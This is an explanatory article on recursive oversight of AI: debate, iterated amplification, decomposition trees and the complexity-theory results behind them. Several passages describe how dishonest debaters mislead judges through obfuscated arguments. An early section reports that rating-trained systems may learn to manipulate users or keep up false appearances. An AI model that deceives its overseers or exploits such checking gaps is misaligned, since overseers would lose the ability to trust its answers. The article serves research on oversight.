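# Recursive oversight: checking a large AI answer through small local checks

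## How can a large answer be checked by checking its parts?

Recursive oversight is a group of methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to judge as a whole. A person judges small pieces of the work, and a fixed procedure, usually aided by other AI systems, turns those judgments into a verdict on all of it. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed the three best-known methods in 2018: debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling.

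Developers need a way to check large answers because of how they train AI systems. In training by human feedback, people compare a system's outputs and say which are better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these ratings, and the developer then adjusts the system until its outputs score highly. This works only if people can tell good outputs from bad. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by what a person can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They can judge others without being able to demonstrate them, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip. In harder cases, even a full explanation does not help people judge the output, because the behaviour is too hard to understand or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice.

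*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network as examples of tasks "beyond human scale". One could judge an economic policy by waiting a few years to see whether the economy grew, but feedback that slow is of little use for training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) adds extremely technical outputs, such as machine code, and actions with delayed effects, such as introducing a new gene into an ecosystem.

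Training on human ratings produces a system that is good at earning ratings. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system trained on user satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate its users. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that because training favours whatever reviewers approve, the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. More ratings would not fix this, because reviewers share many of the same blind spots.

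### Judging the whole and judging a step

Global verification means judging whether a whole output is correct or good, while a local check means judging only one step or one small claim.

Formal mathematics is an unusually clean case of local checking. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude, together with 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs one inference at a time. Lean confirmed every step. But as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), Lean could not check whether the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper, with no premise missing and no definition changed. A person has to compare the two. There is no equivalent of Lean for a city's transport plan or a review of a system's safety. Their steps are in ordinary language, and a person, or a model standing in for one, has to judge them.

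All three methods replace the claim that people can judge the whole output with the weaker claim that they can judge its steps.

- In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer until the dispute comes down to a statement that the judge can settle.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current AI system answer them, the person combines the answers, and the system then trains on the result.
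- In recursive reward modeling, AI systems that have learned simpler tasks help a person to evaluate the output of a more capable system.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a codebase, and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first AI traces the function through that input step by step. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a library of ready-made code, saying that the library doesn't behave as the first AI assumes. The first AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library from the one documented. A person can quickly look up which version the live system runs, without understanding the whole change.

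### The decomposition tree

A decomposition tree is a question together with its subquestions, their subquestions, and so on down to questions that nobody splits further. The claims at the bottom are leaf claims, which the judge must settle directly. At every question above them there is a combining step, the rule that gives the answer to that question from the answers to its subquestions. (Papers on the theory call this rule an aggregator.)

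Christiano and colleagues sketch such a tree for a choice between two designs for a public transit system. The top question splits into the usefulness of each design, its total cost and its risks. Cost splits into construction, maintenance and non-financial costs such as disruption to the city. Estimating the construction cost involves finding comparable projects and what they cost. The cost of one such project is a leaf claim that a person can look up. Combining the answers is less straightforward, because someone has to decide how much usefulness is worth how much money and which risks are acceptable, and these are partly value judgments.

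Suppose that each question in a tree is split into four subquestions, and that this continues for five levels. The tree then has 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 leaf claims and 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 questions above them, each with its own combining step. Suppose also that every small judgment takes fifteen minutes.

| Way of checking | What the person judges | Time | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
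| Judging the whole | The entire answer, at once | Unknown | The person can understand all of it |
| Judging every leaf | 1,024 leaf claims and 341 combining steps | About 341 hours | The person makes almost no mistakes |
| Following one path | One leaf claim and up to five combining steps | At most an hour and a half | Whoever chose the path went to the right place |

Checking every leaf requires no search, but it is slow and needs a very reliable judge. A judge who errs on one leaf in a hundred would make about ten mistakes over the whole tree. Where an answer is accepted only if all its subclaims are judged true, wrongly rejecting one leaf is enough to reject a correct answer. The number of checks also multiplies with each added level. At ten levels the tree has 1,048,576 leaves, while a path from top to bottom has only ten moves.

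A single path can be enough because a wrong answer can be traced down the tree to a specific error. If an answer is wrong, either the step that combines its four subanswers is faulty or at least one of those subanswers is wrong. The same reasoning applies to each wrong subanswer, so following them down leads to a faulty combining step or a false leaf claim after at most five moves. If the whole tree is sound, no path leads to an error. Irving and colleagues therefore treat one path, chosen by capable opponents, as evidence about the entire tree.

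Whether this check finds an error depends on who chooses the path. If exactly one of the 1,024 leaves is false, a judge who picks a leaf at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it, and would have to check 512 leaves for an even chance. An opponent who knows where the error is can go straight to it. In a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes, who studied debate at OpenAI, described one debater as holding the tree and the other as walking down it to look for a flawed leaf. If the walk ends at a good leaf, that is evidence that the whole tree is sound, but only if the searcher was trying to find any flaws and was able to.

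### What local checking needs

Five conditions have to hold before local checks can stand in for a judgment of the whole.

1. A correct decomposition exists: a tree for the right answer whose leaf claims are true and leave out nothing that matters.
2. The judge can check each combining step.
3. The judge can settle the leaf claims.
4. Somebody can find the wrong parts, or else the judge checks every part.
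5. A worker can answer each part without seeing the rest.

The belief that suitable trees exist is called the factored cognition hypothesis. Factored cognition means solving a problem through many small tasks, each done by a worker who sees little of the rest. *Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit research group Ought, introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question. During that time, you can hand up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has fifteen minutes and can call on 100 more. The hypothesis is that a large enough arrangement of this kind can solve essentially any problem. The corresponding hypothesis for checking is that every question has a tree for the correct answer in which the judge can settle every leaf.

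Some problems clearly can be divided into small parts. In a 2018 talk, Ought gave the example of arithmetic, where a long multiplication breaks into shorter ones, and showed that a tree of short tasks can run any computer program. So when a problem can't be solved this way, it is because people working in short tasks can't come up with the right program. The talk's hard case is an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A reader who has worked through the earlier chapters has built up concepts and habits that make the exercise manageable, and it is unclear how strangers with fifteen minutes each could make up for lacking them. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful, because organisations often outperform any single member and because, for their purposes, dividing the work need not be efficient as long as it helps at all. The comparison with organisations is only partly reassuring,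 because colleagues share years of training and can talk to each other all day, and factored cognition gives up most of that.

It also matters whether a good tree only has to exist or someone has to find it. In debate, the AI systems can supply the decomposition, so a person who could never have thought of it may still be able to check it. In the basic form of iterated amplification, the person must come up with useful subquestions. Gaps in the decomposition are a danger with either method, because, as Leike and colleagues warn, if an evaluation neglects one aspect of a task, training may push that aspect in any direction.

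Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current methods can rely on either the leaves or the combining steps. Their test case is a safety assessment of a new AI model. One of its small questions might be how much a certain experiment on a different model reveals about the new one. That question is narrower than whether the new model is safe, but experts could still disagree about it. Decomposition helps as long as people judge the small question more accurately than the large one, and Bowkis and colleagues think it is still unclear how often they do in safety research. The answers are also probabilities that may share hidden assumptions, and no simple rule combines them.

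A false argument can be split so that both sides know some part is wrong but neither can find it. This is called an obfuscated argument. In the regular tree above, the judge would then have to check all 1,024 leaves. Ought's experiments tested whether workers could answer the parts in isolation.

### Some terms from complexity theory

Much of the theory uses terms from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, *n*. For an input of size 100, *n*² is 10,000 steps, which a computer can do easily, while 2ⁿ is a 31-digit number of steps. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible", and in this field also for what a human judge can manage. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial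 time.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time procedure can check. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a long search to solve but can be checked at a glance. Leike and colleagues give the more exact example of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. No known method for finding one is fast in the worst case, but anyone can trace a proposed trip and confirm it. Most researchers believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it. The theorem in Claude's 73,000 lines of Lean is an algebraic analogue of this claim. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says the analogue was long considered a "warmup" for proving the claim itself.

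PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It contains all of NP, since a computer can try every possible proof in turn and reuse the same memory each time. It also contains problems with no known short proof, such as counting the primes below 2ⁿ. A computer can do this by testing the numbers one by one and keeping only a running total. Irving and colleagues use the three classes as an analogy for supervision. A polynomial-time judge can answer questions in P without help, check answers to questions in NP, and decide questions in PSPACE by watching an ideal debate.

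Brown-Cohen and colleagues model the judge as a human-judgment oracle, a black box that answers a question in a single step. A plan for reaching a verdict is then a computer program that can consult the oracle, and the number of consultations measures how much human work the plan requires. The model leaves out tiredness, disagreement between judges and the possibility of misleading them.

Theorists try to prove two guarantees for a checking method, completeness and soundness. Completeness means an honest AI defending a correct answer can win. Soundness means a suitable opponent can defeat an AI defending a wrong answer. Neither is much use alone, since a judge who rejects everything is perfectly sound but never accepts a correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give up some completeness to keep soundness. Their protocol rejects correct answers when the only efficient arguments for them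 are fragile, because it cannot distinguish those arguments from false ones with the same structure.

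## How does debate decide a question by judging a single step?

Debate is a game between two AI systems, usually copies of the same model, in front of a judge who picks the winner. Irving and colleagues define its simplest version in five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
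4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

The judge's instructions can be as short as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The arguing is mainly for training the system. After training, a user can stop the game after the second step and take the answer. People do not have to judge every training game, because a reward model can judge most of them.

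Training debaters to win produces true answers only if true answers win debates. Irving and colleagues therefore base the method on the central claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim, which may hold for some subjects and judges but not others.

### How a dispute narrows

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns because they have no reply left that could change the judge's mind. It does not stop when the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali before being reminded of the passport, and then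 sure of Alaska before learning about the expedited service.

A debater brings up beaches or temperatures only if they expect to win on them, so the debate doesn't cover every consideration. A debater who switches arguments loses. If Alice had answered "Bali" with "Hawaii", Bob would have won, because Bali was already a good enough objection to Alaska. A debater can also win by finding one flaw in the opponent's case, however many other points it contains. These rules would be odd in a conversation where both sides hope to learn something, but they keep the debate on a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments.

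In the code-review example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, each exchange likewise replaces the open question with one that is easier to settle.

| After this move | The open question is | To settle it, the judge would have to |
|---|---|---|
| The coder submits the change | Is the whole change correct? | Read and understand all of it |
| The reviewer names a function and an input | Does the function return the right value there? | Trace the function |
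| The coder traces it and the reviewer disputes one step | Does the library behave as the coder assumes? | Know the library |
| The coder cites the documentation and the reviewer disputes the version | Which version does the live system run? | Look it up |

The judge accepts the other steps of the trace without checking them because the reviewer disputed only one. A different library version also doesn't prove that the function returns a wrong value, since the library might behave the same way in both versions. If it does, the coder should say so instead of arguing about the version number. The version can settle the dispute about the program only because each side could make its best reply at every turn.

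### Alternating moves and PSPACE

To find out which questions such a game can decide, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure, H, which reads the question and the moves and outputs yes or no. Alice wants a yes and Bob wants a no. Both have unlimited computing power, so each finds a winning move whenever one exists.

If nobody makes a move, H answers alone and can decide the problems in P. If Alice makes one move, *x*, she wins when there exists an *x* that makes H output yes, which is the definition of NP with *x* as the proof. If Bob then replies with a move *y*, he will choose one that makes H output no if he can, so Alice wins only if there exists an *x* such that for all *y*, H outputs yes. In the holiday example, *x* is a destination that the judge prefers to every alternative *y*, so a judge who can only compare two places at a time still finds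 the best of them all. Each further move by Alice adds a "there exists", and each further move by Bob adds a "for all".

| Number of moves | Alice wins if | Problems decided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H accepts the question | P |
| 1 | there exists *x* such that H accepts | NP |
| 2 | there exists *x* such that for all *y* H accepts | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| A fixed number *k* | *k* alternating conditions hold | ΣₖP, *k* − 1 levels above NP |
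| Growing polynomially with the question | that many alternating conditions hold | PSPACE |

The last row is the theorem that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom perfect play gives the right answer. The proof is short because a textbook result shows that every problem in PSPACE can be written as such an alternating condition.

The textbook result relies on repeated halving. A computer with *p* bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵖ different states, so if it ever finishes, it does so within 2ᵖ steps. Suppose Alice claims that it finishes with the output "yes". She names the state it is in halfway through. In logical terms, she claims that there exists a midpoint such that, for both halves, the computer gets from one end to the other. Bob chooses the half that he says is wrong, Alice names the state halfway through that half, and so on. After *p* rounds they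 disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. With 1,000 bits of memory, the number of steps may have 302 digits, but the debate takes 1,000 rounds. Debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins by trying every possible sequence of moves in turn.

Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to counting primes. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says there are seven. Asked to split her count between the two halves of the range, she claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first number is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the two. She then claims one prime in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. Bob disputes the second claim, so Alice has to say which of 14 and 15 is prime, and she chooses 15. The judge,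 who has already checked four small additions, now checks whether 15 is prime and finds that it is 3 × 5. Doubling the range adds only one round.

Bob won because he knew which half was wrong every time. If he had guessed, he would have had a 1 in 16 chance of reaching the false claim about 15. For *n*-bit numbers, the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues mention takes about 2 to the power *n*/2 steps, which is more than 10³⁰ for 200-bit numbers. The theorem allows Bob this much computation because it assumes he has unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the assumption of unlimited power too strong. Debaters with limited power can run into obfuscated arguments, and later protocols are meant to work without the assumption.

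### Why two debaters?

In complexity theory, one debater can be enough. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single powerful prover can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE by responding to the verifier's questions. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain why this does not carry over to AI oversight. The result needs an explicit mathematical description of the whole computation, so it fails when the computation consults a black box such as human judgment. The theorem about debate still holds in that case, because two debaters can narrow their disagreement to one question for the black box, which the judge can then ask. A single prover has no opponent to help narrow the question, so if the result depends on every one of the black box's answers, the verifier has to check them all.

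Chen and colleagues nevertheless want to do without the second debater. They object that debate needs two equally capable systems with proper incentives to argue, and that one of them must be truthful. Their alternative uses a single prover. It works, for example, when a computation's result stays the same even if a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong.

Equal ability is the easier of these requirements to meet, since a developer can have a model debate a copy of itself. But equal debaters may still face unequal tasks if inventing a lie takes less work than exposing it. The requirement of truthfulness also depends on the central claim, because Irving and colleagues do not assume that either debater is honest by nature. They hope that honesty will be the way to win, and both debaters are free to defend the same answer.

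### The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw an image the judge could not see. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing a pixel at a time, four or six in total, and could choose only pixels that were part of the writing. The judge then decided which digit fitted the revealed pixels better.

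The judge was a neural network already trained to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels. A search program, rather than a trained network, chose each of the debaters' moves by trying 10,000 continuations and using the judge to evaluate the results. In the main version, the liar had to commit to a particular wrong digit before the first pixel. For each image, Irving and colleagues tried all nine wrong digits, averaged three games for each to reduce noise from the search, and scored the honest debater on its result against the most successful lie. In the other version, the liar made no commitment and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

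| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Honest debaters made a weak judge much more accurate, but a large part of the gain came from requiring the liar to commit to one answer. Without that commitment, the judge was right only 51.0% of the time in four-pixel debates where the honest debater moved first. Later rules for debates in words are also meant to keep debaters consistent. They allow questions to a saved copy of a debater from earlier in the debate, a method Barnes described to Filan. Most of the successful lies in the pixel debates involved the digits 8 and 9. For example, a liar could pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because the honest debater was not allowed to reveal an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink.

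The experiment provides little evidence about narrowing a dispute, because nobody split a claim into subclaims and the judge weighed all the pixels at once. Pixels also can't be false the way statements can. Irving and colleagues did show that when two sides select from the same true evidence, the honest selection can win. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) reports that Kovařík later used debate to train an image classifier.

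An informal game among people came closer to a real debate. The debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was, and each could reveal one pixel to the judge per debate. Alice might say that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, might call it a blade of grass, and Alice would reply that grass would also show green above or below the spot. A debater who thought a claim about a colour was false could disprove it by revealing the pixel, so not challenging the claim amounted to conceding it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they published no figures.

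### How much does the judge have to read?

The judge in the PSPACE theorem reads the entire debate, which can be long. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of it a judge needs to read. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge can read, from the input and the debate together, and still reach the right verdict whatever the dishonest debater says.

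The basic method works on a circuit, a network of gates that each compute one bit from two others. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Suppose a circuit has *s* gates, everyone knows its layout, and Alice claims it outputs 0 on a certain input.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob points to one gate whose value, he says, does not follow from its two inputs.
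3. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then three more bits: the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs.
4. If the value does not follow, Bob wins. He also wins if he has pointed to the final gate and Alice wrote a 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the circuit really outputs 1, Alice has either written a 1 at the final gate or made a mistake earlier. Bob can find the first wrong value by going through the gates from the input upwards. Both inputs to that gate are right, so the wrong value can't follow from them, and the judge will see this. If Alice has written only correct values, Bob has no error to point to. In a circuit with 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits, although Alice has written more than a million.

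The debaters could also walk down the circuit one gate at a time, as in the earlier examples, until they reach a single input bit. The judge then reads one bit per level plus the input bit. For a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 levels, that is 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for the first method, but the first method requires a much longer debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the method to the judge. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step of the calculation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob points to one step. They prove that, for an input of *n* bits, reading a number of bits proportional to log *n* is enough for the judge to decide any problem in PSPACE. The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which also allows the judge a fixed piece of outside help for each input size. The judge cannot read far fewer bits than this. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing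 each one based on the earlier ones, can reach at most 2ˡ different bit positions across all possible debates, so a problem whose answer depends on all *n* input bits requires reading at least log₂ *n* bits. Letting the judge choose bits at random would save at most three.

For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the minimum at around 20 queries. If the calculation that Alice writes out has *n*² steps, their formula gives 43 queries, which is still very few.

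Debate query complexity counts only what the judge reads, not the length of the debate or the debaters' work. In the circuit example this work is manageable, since Alice evaluates *s* gates and Bob can find any mistake by evaluating them again. For PSPACE in general, the debaters must first play the original debate perfectly, which again requires unlimited computing power. The measure also treats all bits alike, although a judge can check an AND gate instantly and without error, while one sentence about a safety test might take an expert an afternoon. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open questions whether debates between real language models scale this way, and how the count changes when debaters have limited power or the judge has to consult human values.

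### Does debate need a full tree of reasons?

So far the honest debater has had a complete decomposition tree to defend. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argued in a forum post, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, that debate might not need one. He worried about judges who can be fooled. For example, a judge who is supposed to check the length of a delivery route might approve any route that the AI describes as "democratic" or "peaceful". Giving the debaters more computing power would then only help them produce more persuasive nonsense.

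Demski's remedy is to assume that every bad argument has what he calls a defeater, an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with it. A misleading defeater counts as a bad argument too, so it also has a defeater. If this is true, the honest debater needs a winning rebuttal to each bad claim but doesn't need a tree of reasons for the right answer. The judge scores each statement as it is made. A debater who gives a convincing rebuttal gains one point and the other debater loses two, while conceding loses nothing, so a beaten debater will prefer to concede. The drawback is that this kind of debate handles a narrower range of problems. The judge evaluates the opening proposal on its merits, and the later rounds only remove deception, so Demski expected it to handle problems like those in NP and was unsure about PSPACE.

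In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah separated two versions of the factored cognition hypothesis. In the strong version, a person can either answer any question directly or split it into subquestions and combine the answers correctly. The weak version requires only that every question with a correct answer has a tree in which a person can verify each leaf claim and, assuming the subanswers are right, each combining step. Iterated amplification relies on the strong version because the person does the splitting. Debate needs only the weak version, provided that the debaters can find the tree. Given such a tree, an honest debater who speaks first always wins a debate of unlimited length, since each objection brings the dispute one level closer to a leaf claim that the judge will confirm.

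Shah also argued that Demski's assumption implied the weak version, so it gained nothing. Demski replied with a counterexample. Suppose Plato ate fish two days before he met Socrates, and no evidence of it survives. "Fish" is then the correct answer to a question about Plato's lunch, but no tree of reasons supports it. Rebuttals can protect a judge from bad arguments without supplying good arguments for everything that is true. Shah conceded the point, and Demski conceded that his scoring rule helped only under assumptions that made debate look doomed anyway. One problem with the rule is that a debater who fears a dishonest rebuttal may concede to a lie.

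The discussion also revealed an unstated condition in both versions of the hypothesis: at least some honest arguments must have no convincing rebuttal. If the judge can be talked out of any claim, true or false, the last speaker wins and honesty has no advantage. Demski preferred to hope that dishonest rebuttals are merely harder to find during training. He admitted that it would be hard to become confident of this, and he came away with somewhat less faith in debate.

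Which version matters depends on the purpose of the debate. Defeaters alone might be enough to keep a judge from accepting a harmful proposal. But recursive oversight is meant to confirm answers that the judge could never have checked, and that requires at least the weak version of factored cognition.

### What the judge must be able to check

For a debate over a decomposition tree, the judge has to get three kinds of local check right.

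- **The leaf claim at the end of the path.** The judge sees only one leaf, but the opponent chooses which. A dishonest opponent will head for the leaf where the judge is most likely to go wrong, so the judge must be reliable on every leaf of the honest debater's tree.
- **The combining steps along the path.** The judge must be able to tell whether correct subanswers would give the correct answer. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have all parties agree on the combining rule in advance. A claim might count as true if all its subclaims are true, or if most of the published studies support it. The judge may refuse a valid split that is too hard to check, but must never accept one in which correct subanswers lead to a wrong answer.
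- **Whether a reply addresses the opponent's argument.** Demski imagines a debater who has to attack a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Instead of disputing one of its steps, the debater offers a separate proof that 2 + 2 = 5 and challenges the other side to find the mistake in an argument that never ends. Shah's answer is to make debaters dispute specific subclaims, or else to explore both arguments at twice the cost.

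The judge may not need to understand every word. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that one lemma is the first mistake and so accepts everything before it. If the dispute narrows to a single inference, a judge who has never heard of a "free functor" may still see that the conclusion follows from premises both sides accept. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this and leave open whether people can do it reliably.

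When the judge cannot read all the material, such as a large collection of documents, the debaters must also be able to show short extracts that they cannot fake. Irving and colleagues remark that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

A tree also has to be shallow enough for the debate to reach a leaf claim before it ends. Shah thought that some questions presumably have no tree within a given depth. For these, Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that the question can't be settled in the time allowed, and have the judge reward the debater if the argument holds up. The judge then has to distinguish justified claims of ignorance from excuses, and debate becomes useless if excuses succeed too often.

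Some wrong answers pass every local check. Suppose the question is about a typical outcome of a random process, and Alice presents a run of 1,000 coin tosses that all came up heads. Heads is plausible for any single toss, so Bob has no step to dispute, although the whole run is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues point out that their halving method fails for random simulations for this reason, and they leave the problem open. Bob could sometimes expose the trick with an overall measure, such as the share of heads, but they doubt that such a measure always exists. He could also present a second plausible run with a very different outcome, but a dishonest debater could do the same against a fair sample.

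## What does iterated amplification need from each subquestion?

Iterated amplification trains a model on answers that a person and several copies of the model have worked out together. It uses the whole decomposition tree, because every answer feeds into the answer above it, whereas a debate follows only one path through the tree.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) bases the method on two assumptions. A person who can't do or judge the whole task can still split it into clear parts, and can do very small instances of it. For example, someone defending a computer network might separately consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. A very small instance would be deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

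### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues run four processes side by side:

1. A person receives a question and asks a subquestion. The current model answers it, and the person asks another, which may depend on the first answer. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person answers the original question.
2. A second model learns from these records to imitate the person, both in choosing subquestions and in combining the answers.
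3. The imitator takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the current model's help.
4. The current model trains on these questions and final answers, so that it learns to give the combined answer directly.

The first and third processes are called amplification because a person or imitator with several helpers should do better than one copy of the model alone. Researchers call the fourth process distillation.

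At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only the questions they could have answered alone. The model learns to copy those answers. The person can then use the model's help to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns to copy those answers too.

The imitator saves human time because learning to split questions and combine answers takes far fewer examples than learning the whole task. With an imitator, most training answers also depend on its judgment rather than directly on the person's.

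Programs that play Go improve in a similar way, by searching ahead with their current skill and then training on what the search found. Go's rules determine who won, but amplification has no outside score, so the only definition of a good answer is the way the person splits questions and combines the results. If the person gives too little weight to disruption when comparing two transit systems, the model will learn to do the same.

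### The ideal limit

Suppose every round of training works perfectly. After the first round, the model answers as the person would alone. After the second, it answers as the person would with helpers who each answer as the person would alone. If each question has four subquestions, after six rounds the model stands in for 1,365 people, one for every question and leaf claim in a five-level tree, and each of them handles at most four subquestions.

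If the rounds go on forever, the model answers as the person would if they could consult a machine that answers exactly as they would with access to the same machine. Researchers call this limit HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". It is an open question whether such a tree of people consulting copies of themselves would give good answers, and a separate one whether training can come close to it. If the person is cautious and refuses to act on anything they don't fully understand, the tree is more likely to reflect their wishes but is also less capable.

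The trained model doesn't have to work through the tree. Christiano and colleagues expect it to find shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole, which they consider an advantage because solving a problem in separate pieces can be very inefficient. But the finished model then gives an answer without the subanswers behind it, so there is no tree to inspect.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small computing problems. They replaced the person with a fixed rule they had written for splitting each problem.

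| Task | How the rule splits a question | Times training consulted the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Find where an item ends up after up to 63 identical shuffles | Do half the shuffles, then the other half from there | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined through other variables | Look up the definition and evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Add up a function over all strings that match a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
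| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the way, and add one to the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Find the label of the group a point belongs to | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, and ask about that | 20,000 |

To work out where an item goes after 12 shuffles, for example, the rule uses the model to find where 6 shuffles take it, and then where 6 more take it from there. The rule could also include primitive questions, such as where a single shuffle takes an item, and these always received correct answers. Problems started at size 8. Each time the model could predict at least 85% of its training answers, they grew harder, towards size 64.

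The experiments compared amplification with ordinary supervised training, in which a model is given the correct answer to every question. Amplification reached similar accuracy with at worst a modest slowdown, and used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed no correct answers to whole problems and used the splitting rule at most 24,000 times. The training loop was therefore stable, even though the model learned from answers its own copies had helped produce.

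The experiments don't test whether people can split real questions into subquestions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that learning to imitate the untidy ways people split questions might not be feasible. Each task also had a known solution and a single right answer. The mix of training questions already included all the subquestions the splitting rule would produce, whereas in a realistic case the developer would have to build that mix.

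### Nobody points to the error

In theory, amplification and debate are about equally powerful. Irving and colleagues match each to a definition of PSPACE, debate to games with polynomially many moves and amplification to recursion to polynomial depth. But at a fixed depth, debate can do more. In the holiday example, a judge who can compare only two destinations at a time can find the best one through a two-move debate. With 1,024 destinations, amplification would need something like a knockout tournament with ten levels of comparisons.

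The other difference is how errors are found. A debater gains by showing the judge the opponent's mistake, but in basic amplification no participant has the job of looking for mistakes. If a copy of the model gives the wrong cost for an existing tram line, the person combining the answers sees only a number, so the error passes into the estimated construction cost, then the total cost, and then the choice between the two transit systems.

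Sometimes the person can catch such errors. The 2018 rule for distances gets the first point on the path from the model and checks that it is next to the start. If it isn't, the rule returns a question mark instead of a distance. This works only for errors that a simple test can reveal. Obfuscated arguments are a problem for amplification too, because a question can split into parts that the model cannot answer reliably, with no sign of which answer is wrong.

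An error can go uncorrected despite evidence against it if no participant has to look for that evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs by AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps. In 72% of those runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it.

Irving and colleagues suggest training the part of the system that asks subquestions so that it exposes inconsistencies in the answers. Amplification would then have an opponent too, and would no longer depend on a person to think of the right questions.

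### How errors multiply

Iterated amplification has no opponent to challenge wrong answers, so every answer the result depends on must be right or be corrected. Suppose a result requires 1,000 steps to be right, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right. The chance that they all are is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each step has a 99% chance instead, the overall chance falls to about 1 in 23,000.

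In a tree, wrong answers become more common at each level up. If 1% of the leaf answers are wrong in the five-level tree with four subquestions per question, and one wrong subanswer spoils the answer above it, then about 4% of the answers one level up are wrong, even if every combining step is perfect. The share rises to 15%, 47% and 92% over the next three levels, and the top answer is almost certainly wrong. Christiano and colleagues saw a much milder effect, with accuracy at each depth slightly lower than the model's accuracy one level below.

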